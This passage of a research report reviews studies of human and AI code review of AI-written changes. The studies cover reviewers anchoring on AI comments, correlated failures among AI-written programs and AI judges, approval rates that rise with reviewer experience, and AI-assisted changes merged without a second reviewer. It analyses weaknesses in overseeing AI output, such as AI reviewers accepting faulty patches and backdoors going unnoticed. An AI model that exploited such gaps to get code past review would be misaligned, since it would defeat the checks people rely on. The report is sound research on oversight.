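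Developers who reviewed code unaided found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those who started with ChatGPT's review found the same median share, although ChatGPT had already pointed out 42% on average. They kept most of its comments and found few other issues themselves. ChatGPT missed, for example, that a number-conversion program used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. Across all the programs, unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who had ChatGPT's review. Even a perfect list of the issues saved no time, because reviewers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

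Reviewers in this experiment mostly looked where ChatGPT had pointed, so they gave less attention to the faults it missed than they would have without it. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and current models find many more faults. This makes the reviewers' behaviour more important, because better comments give them more reason to look where the AI points.

A person who reads the model's comments first will notice fewer issues of their own, so the team loses a second way of looking at the code. People and models evidently notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested, and raised many other issues, of which about 40% were meaningful. Tufano and colleagues suggest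 showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. This gives up only a possible time saving, which their experiment did not find.

In a randomised trial at Meta, reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes that a tool had suggested in response to their comments. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers felt responsible for checking the fix as well as the original code, roughly as Mosier's result would predict. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to the code's authors but collapsed them for reviewers. Meta judged safety by review time, so the trial does not show whether the checking that Meta removed had been catching faults.

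### Separate programs that fail together

The best-known test of whether people working separately make different errors comes from software built for high reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to one another, and the system runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority's answer. The method depends on different versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

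Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in certain geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures. Eckhardt and Lee's result about harder inputs would predict this pattern.

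Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different languages made this mistake.

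Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs failed on about 173 inputs on average. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, but many failed on about that number because two members shared the same mistake and outvoted the third.

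In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea more broadly, with 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

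AI models that judge other models' work show the same pattern. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine judges and the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, that comes to 2.2. Kohli also counted the items on which all nine judges were wrong. There were 51 in about 1,000, where independence would predict less than one. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were worth about 3.5. A team that sees nine AI reviewers agree has much less evidence than it seems to have.

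Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds substantially more shared errors among models with the same developer or base architecture. It also finds more among individually accurate models, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* concludes that model family alone does not explain the shared errors, and that changing the family, prompt style or random seed used in training does not remove them. Two of its judges that differed only in that seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These results support mixing developers as a partial remedy.

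### When author, reviewer and approver share a model

Suppose an AI agent misreads one sentence in a requirement and writes good code that does the wrong thing. Its tests pass because they rest on the same misreading. An AI reviewer from the same developer reads the requirement the same way and raises no objection. The human approver, who has 12 minutes, asks a third model to explain the change and gets a clear argument that it is correct. The change now has passing tests, a clean AI review and a human approval, all of which depend on the same misreading.

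Some approvers already work roughly this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. At least one checked an AI reviewer's claim by asking Claude Code, and another called a claim correct while admitting they had not read all the code.

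An AI reviewer may be a weak check even before anyone relies on it too much. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written patches. All the patches had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. The models accepted between 45% and 51% of those 55 at the highest of three effort settings, and between 65% and 78% at the lowest. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the selection favored hard cases and, for 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Two of the researchers, including the lead, work for Trust My Bot, which builds a tool with an AI review step, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

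Asking the same model again may not catch an error it missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a very small experiment with one bug planted in each of five functions. For one function, all five runs of the AI reviewer flagged an assumption unrelated to the bug and declared the faulty code correct.

Suppose the AI reviewer misses half of the example team's 20 faulty changes a week, and the human approver, working alone, misses 30%. If their misses are independent, about three faulty changes a week get past both. If the approver relies on a related model and the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.39, as those of Kohli's judges did, the joint-miss formula adapted to unequal miss rates gives about five. If the approver looks only at what the AI reviewer flags, at least ten get through, compared with six if the approver worked without an AI reviewer.

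The first two figures show why AI review is worth having, and the last shows how a team can lose its benefit. The reviewer who differs most from a team's other reviewers is probably a person who forms a view of the code before consulting any model. But varied reviewers can't make up for an unclear request. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, and only correcting the specification could have prevented them.

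### Whether AI users learn to read code

Until recently, most approvers learned to read code by writing and repairing it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AI use impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it brought no significant gain in efficiency.

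Reading and debugging code are the skills an approver needs most. If junior engineers learn less of them, a company will have fewer people to promote when its present approvers leave, and approval will stay with those who learned before AI assistance was common. The experiments do not show this happening. They study people learning something new, so they provide little evidence on whether experienced approvers lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale at which people use AI, and that usage records cover that scale without measuring learning. The paper says its argument does not depend on proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

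### Short tasks and lone reviewers

All the code review experiments with volunteers were brief. Iannone's participants had at most 75 minutes and Khojah's about an hour. They had no queue of other changes to review and no colleague waiting to merge, and they would never have to repair what they let through. Tufano's small programs contained an average of four planted issues each, whereas only one change in 20 at the example team has a fault. If Wolfe's finding carries over to code, people in such experiments are more alert to faults than approvers at work, so their miss rates are too low as estimates for approvers. But approvers know their own systems and the volunteers did not, which should make approvers better at finding faults.

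The participants also worked alone. Only the visual search and image-sorting studies offer much evidence about the effect of adding reviewers, and it is not encouraging. Epping and colleagues simulated group votes from individual answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together for rare targets, the pairs found no more than people searching alone. Neither study involved code, AI authors or a rule that lets each person block a change. None of the code review experiments gave the same stream of AI-written changes to four approvers and to 40, with the same total hours, and counted the faults that got through.

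## What code repositories record about people who review AI-written changes

The code review experiments in the last section lasted little more than an hour, but code-hosting services keep records of reviewers' everyday work for years. When someone reviews a pull request on GitHub, the site stores the reviewer's name, the time, any comments and one of three verdicts: approve, request changes, or comment without deciding. Researchers have used these records to follow thousands of people's reviews over months, mostly in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

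### How unevenly the work falls

In the GitHub data that Yu and colleagues used, the 400 busiest reviewers gave 68% of the reviews. They averaged about 29 reviews each over seven months, while everyone else averaged fewer than three. The load was also uneven among the 400, whose median was 17.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) tracks 2,591 open-source maintainers, who decide what gets merged into a project, over two years. A typical maintainer reviewed one or two pull requests a month, and the heaviest month for any one maintainer had about 380 (both figures are converted from the logarithms in the paper). At the example team's 12 minutes per review, that month would have taken 76 hours.

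Both studies count each person's reviews across all the projects in the data, so their figures don't show what share of a single project's approvals came from each person.

The largest study of companies is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November revision, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. That limits who can take on more reviewing, but it doesn't show that few people know the code. If six engineers know the checkout code, a review by any of them counts towards the 82.8%.

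Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, recounts a more extreme case from an interview in the same research. A junior engineer worked on a project where only one person, a senior engineer, could approve changes, and the senior engineer got to the junior's work about once a week.

### Approval rises as reviewers gain experience

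Yu and colleagues examined whether their 400 repeat reviewers became more lenient by comparing the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record. The pull requests came from five coding agents between January and July 2025, in projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict rather than rejections.

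Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The shift toward approval was modest, at a quarter of a standard deviation.

Dividing each record into tenths makes the difference look larger, because the ends of a rising trend naturally differ more than its halves. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

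Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and the average number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The median time between an agent opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. This includes time the request spent in a queue, so the increase does not show that reviewers spent longer reading.

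To check whether reviewers had become more lenient about everything, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' work and 37.8% of people's. By June, approval of people's work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. The gap was even wider in July, but the data for that month include only 207 reviews of human-written changes.

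These results don't show how much harm concentration does. The trend is measured in tenths of each person's reviews, whether that person did ten or 100, so it doesn't show whether someone's hundredth review is less careful than their tenth. Giving most of the work to a few people makes leniency worse if it keeps growing with every review. If it levels off after the first dozen, spreading the work would do little except bring more people to that level. The study does not report whether the heaviest reviewers changed more than the others.

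### Why approval might rise

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserve more trust. They may have faced a growing backlog and approved changes when in doubt. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less because earlier changes had turned out fine.

They favour habituation over increased trust as the explanation, mainly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most (correlation −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely become more trusting would approve more often but inspect as closely as before.

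This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers usually have less to write about when they approve a change than when they ask for revisions. A reviewer who reads as carefully as ever but finds fewer faults will therefore approve more and comment less, which would produce the same correlation. Inspecting a reliable author's work less closely can also be sensible, as the researchers partly concede.

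There is little direct evidence for the backlog explanation. Changes that had waited longer were hardly more likely to be approved, and the correlation of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. But a reviewer with a long queue may hurry through every change in it, including the newest, and this test would not detect that.

Better agents could explain much of the rise. Developers updated the main agents during 2025, and reviewers should approve more changes if the code improves. The researchers tried to separate the effects of time and experience by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer's record, using the date and the number of past reviews to predict approval. Experience predicted approval for 65% of reviewers, while the date on average predicted almost nothing. However, each person's review count rises with the date, and a model can barely separate the two effects with a median of 17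 reviews per person.

The comparison with human-written changes rules out a general loosening of standards, but not other explanations. For example, developers may have given agents more of the easy jobs and kept the hard ones. Approval would then rise for agents and fall for people even if every reviewer stayed equally strict. The typical size of the agents' pull requests did not shrink, but size does not reliably indicate difficulty.

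Practice at using agents could also explain the figures. The person who asks an agent for a change may also review it, and with practice people write clearer requests and get better code back. As reviewers gained experience, they would then have less to comment on and would approve more of agents' work, but not more of other people's. The study does not separate reviews of changes the reviewer had requested from reviews of changes someone else had requested.

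These explanations can be tested by looking at what happened to the approved code. The share of approved changes that later needed repair should have grown if reviewers had become careless, and stayed level or fallen if agents or requests had improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they describe this as a crucial limitation. The rise in approval is therefore well supported, but habituation remains only a plausible cause. The experiments on rare targets give some independent reason to expect habituation.

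### Changes that no second person reviewed

Leniency matters only if somebody reviews the change. Bodkin and colleagues measured how often people reviewed changes in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

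AI-written changes can be identified when the tool leaves a trace, such as a note in the commit or a telltale branch name. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. Some tools leave none, so the true share is probably higher, and the changes without a trace include some that AI wrote.

The review rate for changes without a trace of AI stayed close to 80% throughout. The rate for changes with a trace was typically about eight percentage points lower, and it was 71% in June 2026. But the gap disappears when each project is weighted by its number of core contributors instead of its number of changes, which puts both rates at 78% in June.

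An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a project with 40 contributors merges 300 AI-written changes a month and reviews 80% of them, while a project with two contributors merges 100 and reviews 40%. Together they review 70% of the 400 changes, but the average weighted by contributors is 78%, because the two-person project has little weight. Bodkin and colleagues' result suggests that most contributors work on projects that review AI-written changes about as often as others, and that projects with many changes and few people pull the overall rate down. The second finding matters more to a report on scarce reviewers, and weighting by contributors almost hides it.

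A small set of very busy accounts had the lowest review rates. Bodkin and colleagues set aside 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter, and call their owners fleet operators. The researchers selected these accounts by volume alone, so although the name suggests people who run many AI agents at once, some may be running scripts that update version numbers. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to a quarterly median of 40%.

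The busy accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2% over the same period. The paper's monthly figures imply that the share of changes merged without a human review rose from 24% in early 2024 to 31% in the second quarter of 2026. Without the busy accounts, it barely moved, from 22.5% to 23%. In that last quarter, about 45,000 changes were merged without a human review, and 40 accounts wrote about 38% of them. The concentration here is among authors, with those 40 accounts averaging about 550 merged changes each that quarter, most of them without a human review.

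Other researchers have found far lower review rates for some AI-assisted work. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared AI-assisted pull requests from 2025 with 174,567 human-written ones from the same projects. When a person opened the request with an agent's help, 79% of the merged changes had no comment or review from any other person. The figure was 20% for changes that people wrote alone and under 2% for requests that an agent opened under its own account.

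Whose name is on the request may partly explain why projects recorded reviews for nearly everything from an agent's account but not for most of what people submitted with an agent's help. If a developer asks Copilot for a change and Copilot opens the request, the developer's check appears in the record as a review by someone other than the author. If the developer runs an agent on a laptop and opens the request personally, the same check leaves no record because the developer is the author. The 79% is therefore evidence that a second person was usually missing, but not that nobody read the code.

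Gao and colleagues also found that newcomers who used AI got the least feedback. Of the merged AI-assisted changes from people with no earlier code in the project, 87% had no outside feedback, compared with 61% for the project's main contributors. Without AI, newcomers got more reviews and comments than the main contributors. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes took an average of about four hours to merge, while their unassisted ones took more than three and a half days. The researchers suspect that newcomers use AI for easy fixes. They did not link usernames belonging to the same person, so some of these newcomers may be established developers with a second account.

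In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written pull requests that projects had accepted by August 2025. Only 1,501, or 22%, had any review comments, and developers accepted about three-quarters without modifying the agent's code. A project's most active contributors commented slightly more than others. Less active contributors were more likely to merge an agent's change without running the automated tests, which left those changes unchecked by either tests or a second person.

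Raw comment counts can exaggerate how much of the review humans do. Cynthia and colleagues began with 9,403 comments and had 2,735 left after removing comments from bots and people outside their sample, mere acknowledgements, and comments in other languages.

### Fewer comments, longer changes

Bodkin and colleagues also counted reviewers' comments on specific lines of code. For every thousand lines that people reviewed, the number of comments fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. The researchers describe this as suggestive of reduced attention. Their figures also allow a count of comments per change, which gives a milder picture:

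| Merged changes | Share with a human review | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per thousand lines | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, ordinary accounts | 78% | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no trace of AI | 79% | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, trace of AI | 71% | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| June 2026, very busy accounts | 20% | 732 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For ordinary accounts, comments per change fell by about 24%. The rest of the drop came from longer changes. Reviewers wrote as many comments on an AI-written change as on any other, although AI-written changes were more than a quarter longer.

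Whether that means reviewers took less care depends on what the extra lines are. The count includes files that a program generated or that developers copied in from elsewhere, and reviewers reasonably skip many of those. But if the extra lines were ordinary code, reviewers had far more to understand and wrote less about it. The median regular contributor's output grew from about 6,300 lines a quarter in early 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026.

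### What happens when an AI reviewer joins

An AI reviewer might relieve overloaded maintainers. GitHub released its Copilot reviewer as a public preview in February 2025, and maintainers began using it at different times. Xu and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate its effect, comparing 689 maintainers before and after their first Copilot-assisted review with others who had not yet used it, across 3,937 projects written mainly in Python.

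After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, and each had about 14% more review comments. Part of the increase came from people, whose submissions jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising. The researchers suggest that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more.

Copilot seemed to speed up some decisions. When a person had written the change, a Copilot review was associated with a 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment. For changes from automated accounts, a Copilot review was associated with a chance about 21% lower. The advantage shrank as changes grew longer and human reviewers had more to read.

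The paper calls this a natural experiment, but maintainers chose when to start using Copilot. Someone might have turned it on because they expected a busy month, in which case Copilot did not cause the extra work. The analysis leaves out each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed request to reduce this problem, but that helps only a little if the busy period lasted for weeks.

Only 13 of the 119 automated accounts were AI agents, and they opened 1.7% of all the pull requests. The others followed fixed rules, for example to update the outside code libraries that a project uses. The slow merging of automated changes is therefore only weak evidence of how maintainers treat work from a coding agent. The finding that the AI reviewer did not reduce the number of decisions human reviewers had to make still applies.

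### Slower and fuller reviews inside companies

Unlike volunteers, who can leave a pull request open for months, a company's reviewers have colleagues and customers waiting. The August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper compares 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the increase in tasks finished was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become bigger and found no sign of it.

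The economists attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often ended with a request for revisions. In the November version, as Woodruff reports it, pull requests rose by 35.7% and finished tasks by 13.7%, a result the economists call borderline. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%.

Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Successive AI tools together raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 180%, but raised the number of projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. This gap is consistent with a review bottleneck but doesn't prove one, because review is only one of several stages between a commit and a release.

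The economists Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. These results contradict Woodruff's claim, made in an essay two days earlier, that overloaded reviewers usually approve changes without checking them properly. Woodruff withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

If the example team followed the same path, its agents would produce 543 changes a week instead of 400, and its review time would grow from 80 hours to about 115. Each change would get 12.7 minutes, slightly more than before. In the earlier calculations, care collapsed as output grew because review hours were held fixed, but these firms apparently increased theirs. It is unclear how long they can keep moving coders to review, since an eightfold rise in output would leave the example team with no coders to move.

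Woodruff reports that the active part of a review, after someone had picked up the change, took 58.5% longer, but that time probably includes hours when the reviewer was waiting for the author to revise something. If reviewers had worked that much longer on each change, with 35.7% more changes to review, total review work would have more than doubled, but the estimated increase is 43.4%. The extra comments are better evidence of care than the longer reviews are, although they may also mean that the code was worse. Pipeline Mag favours that explanation, because requests for changes nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size.

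New rules may also have slowed reviews. One of the 21 engineers the economists interviewed said their company had suffered outages from AI-generated code and now required a senior engineer to approve such code. This kind of rule lengthens the queue even if each reviewer works as before, and it concentrates approval among even fewer people.

The firms are not typical either. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier analysis of data from the same platform, describe them as clients that had opted into research. A company that pays to measure its engineers' work and shares the records probably manages review more carefully than most. This may explain why comments per change rose in these firms but fell in the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied. Chen and Stratton also estimate the effect of adopting agents by comparing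 firms that adopted at different times, while Bodkin and colleagues compare one period with another.

The paper also suggests why companies might not keep this up. In the economists' projections, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review doesn't get faster, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff expects executives to respond by pressing for faster approvals. A team can approve changes faster by using better tools or by checking less, and its average approval time wouldn't show which it had done.

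Figures that software vendors publish about their own customers deserve less weight. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports figures from one vendor, Faros, whose customers saw the median length of a review rise by 441.5% and merges without any review rise by 31.3%. Osmani warns that such companies are selling into this market. The 31.3% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since the share could have risen from 3% to 4% or from 30% to 39%.

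Jellyfish reports that pull requests more than doubled after 18 of its engineers began using an AI reviewer. The company says the engineers shipped code differently rather than writing more of it. A count of pull requests can double just because people split their work into smaller pieces. Chen and Stratton also use Jellyfish's data, but say the company checked their manuscript only for proprietary information.

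### What leaves no record

A reviewer who studies a change for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves it without opening the file. Reviewers may also run the code on their own machines or talk it over with the author without leaving a record. Comments are the usual proxy for attention, but a careful reviewer has little to comment on in a good change. To observe attention directly, researchers need something like the eye tracking that Khojah and colleagues used, which nobody can apply to thousands of people at work.

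Missed faults are even harder to count, because a researcher has to trace each failure to the change that caused it and then to the person who approved that change. Chen and Stratton's bug reports come closest, but Woodruff points out that they are far from a count of outages and that the paper contains no data on incidents. Bug reports also include only the faults that somebody has found, so a backdoor that an approver missed last year may not appear in any record yet.

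Most of the public evidence comes from popular open-source projects, which differ from the private repositories where AI companies build their models. AI companies allow fewer people to see the code and have a stronger commercial reason to merge it quickly. Bodkin and colleagues add that open-source contributors have reasons to hide their use of AI, which makes it harder to compare AI-written changes with human-written ones.

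A company could answer several of these questions from its existing records, which show who approved each change, how many others that person approved the same week, and which changes the company later had to reverse. It could use them to test whether changes approved by its busiest approvers fail more often than changes of similar difficulty approved by others.

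## What reviewers say in surveys and interviews

Reviewers usually know how carefully they read a change, even if they left no record of it. Newman and colleagues conducted the largest study of reviewers' own accounts. They interviewed 24 developers at one large software company, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The company is unnamed in the paper, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

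### What has become harder, and what has not

Of the respondents who answered a question about the previous six weeks, 62% agreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult and 18% disagreed. Among people who had reviewed code professionally before AI wrote any of it, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. In the same group, 56% said review drained them more than before (24% disagreed), and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it.

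The researchers also asked whether particular problems had become more or less frequent:

| Problem | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
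| The change lacked evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same mistakes appeared in many changes | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The improvements in the last two rows make the complaints more credible, since people who simply disliked AI would probably have marked everything as worse. But better descriptions may not help reviewers much. Some interviewees said AI-written descriptions often left out why the author wanted the change.

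Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now caught the small faults. Others had shifted because they had run out of time or energy, including one who "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". The second group's reviews are less likely to catch a hidden backdoor or a fault like the wrong number base in Tufano's experiment, because a change containing either can still have a sensible design.

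### Why AI reviewers don't seem to help people keep up

Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review, or saw AI-written review comments, did not have an easier time keeping up, no matter how often they did so. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. Yet 78% of the people asked about AI's effects said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster.

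The two results come from largely different people. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers randomly gave most respondents questions about either the difficulties of review or the use of AI for it. The results therefore don't show whether the people who felt faster were also keeping up.

Overloaded reviewers may also be the most likely to turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose a reviewer with 100 changes a week adopts a tool that cuts the time for each from 12 minutes to ten, while a colleague with 30 changes continues without it. The reviewer using the tool still spends almost 17 hours a week on review, and the colleague spends six. A survey of the two would link AI use with difficulty, even though the tool saved its user more than three hours a week.

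Comparing each person's difficulty now with their difficulty before doesn't remove this problem, because the people whose queues grew most had the most reason to adopt AI. The tool might also save time that new submissions then use up, as Xu and colleagues' study of open-source maintainers suggests. Or people might feel faster without being faster, since Tufano and colleagues measured no time saving. A company could help separate these explanations by giving an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams and tracking their queues.

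After relying on AI in a review, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they had not examined the change closely enough themselves. The most common use of AI, reported by 79%, was to understand the change and guide the review. The approver in the earlier example came to share the AI models' misreading by using them this way.

### The busiest reviewers and everyone else

The researchers recruited 17 of their 24 interviewees from two large repositories, first contacting the people who had commented on the most pull requests. One of these 17 reviewed about 100 pull requests a week in six to ten hours, or 3.6 to 6 minutes each, which matches the less generous estimate for the example team. Another reviewed 30 in one or two hours. But the load varied widely, and the median among the 21 interviewees who gave a number was only about 15 a week.

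Interviewees and survey respondents disagreed about how authors behaved. Interviewees described authors who passed comments to an agent without understanding them, sent revisions that ignored the reviewer's concerns, and repeated mistakes the reviewer had already blocked. In the survey, people who said that repeated mistakes, unhelpful revisions and disrespect for their time had become rarer outnumbered those who said they had become more common.

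Newman and colleagues suggest that people with a heavy review load may meet careless authors more often. If so, the survey understates how bad conditions are for the people who do most of the reviewing, because it counts each person once, however many changes they review. If all four of the example team's approvers say authors have become careless and the other 36 engineers have no complaint, only 10% of the team reports a problem, even though those four people give every approval.

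Other explanations are possible. One of the two repositories contains a lot of old code, which AI tools handle badly, and an interview gives people more room to complain than a multiple-choice question does. Respondents reported how many hours they spent reviewing, but the paper does not break down the survey answers by those hours. That comparison would show whether heavy reviewers at the company generally have more trouble.

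The interviews also suggest why AI makes experience less useful to a busy reviewer. One developer used to review trusted colleagues' work less strictly, but now has to check every change as if an intern had written it, because knowing who submitted the code no longer shows how much thought went into it. The extra checking takes more time for someone who reviews many authors' work than for someone who occasionally checks a teammate's.

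### Who bears the cost of an unprepared change

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. 78% had seen the number of pull requests needing review rise since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the rise moderate or significant.

The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the work an author leaves to the reviewer by submitting a change that looks finished but lacks a clear purpose, proper checks or someone to maintain it. Of 128 usable answers about differences in effort, 43% described strain or frustration at having to do this work. One respondent gave the example of a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

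At that rate, the author has a good reason to submit the change even though the organisation loses 50 minutes. If only a few people can approve changes, the loss also falls on those with the least time to spare. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each author gains by using up reviewers' shared time. Its evidence is 1,154 forum posts from discussions found by searching for "ai slop", so it shows what people complain about but not how common the complaints are.

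Reviewers often respond by putting less into their reviews. In 57% of the same 128 answers to Rahman and colleagues' survey, respondents said that reviewers put more time or teaching into a change when its author had visibly made an effort. At Newman and colleagues' company, 62% of respondents said their review conversations felt less like mentoring than before. Putting less into reviews saves busy reviewers time now, but it means less training for the junior engineers who might later share the work.

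### A causal account from practitioners' opinions

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to work out how these problems cause one another. They had AI models label the claims in a sample of 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads, then assembled the claims by hand into a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links.

The diagram starts with agents producing more code than reviewers can handle. Reviewers then skim, so each review is faster but catches fewer faults. They also spend more of the week reviewing and less programming, which many find tiring and discouraging, so they put less care into the next review. Reviewers are more tempted to skim when code looks clean, but read more closely if they are suspicious of AI.

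A reviewer who skims also learns less about the system and gets less practice at finding faults. Later reviews then take longer or catch less, which increases the pressure to skim. If so, an approver's 12 minutes would accomplish less after a year of hurried reviews than they do today. The simple models earlier in this report omit this effect because they treat a reviewer's skill as fixed.

Agarwal and colleagues make clear that this account is a set of hypotheses. Practitioners agree that load causes skimming, but their agreement doesn't prove it, and some of the articles come from companies that sell review tools or may be AI-written. Researchers could test the account by measuring missed faults. If the loop is real, reviewers whose load has been heavy for months should miss more than equally experienced colleagues having one busy week.

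None of the 17 propositions the paper offers for testing concerns how review work is divided among people. Its reasoning could support either side of the argument about concentration, since four overloaded approvers might lose skill by skimming, while 40 occasional reviewers might never practice enough to gain it.

### Where the answers and the records disagree

Surveys and repository data both show that individual changes have become larger and the volume of work has grown. The evidence on how carefully people review is more mixed. Nearly half of Newman and colleagues' respondents reported falling short of their own standards more often than before, which fits the drop in comments that Bodkin and colleagues measured in open-source projects. Chen and Stratton, however, found that reviewers at companies wrote more comments and asked for more revisions after coding agents arrived. These findings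 are compatible, because reviewers can put more work into each change than before and still do less than the larger changes require.

Reviewers' stated caution about AI is harder to reconcile with the approval records. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests. For a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52% said they were likely to accept a human-written change and 20% an AI-written one. Respondents were also less willing to accept AI's work for the other seven kinds of change. Yet by mid-2025, the repeat reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues were approving agents' work more often than people's.

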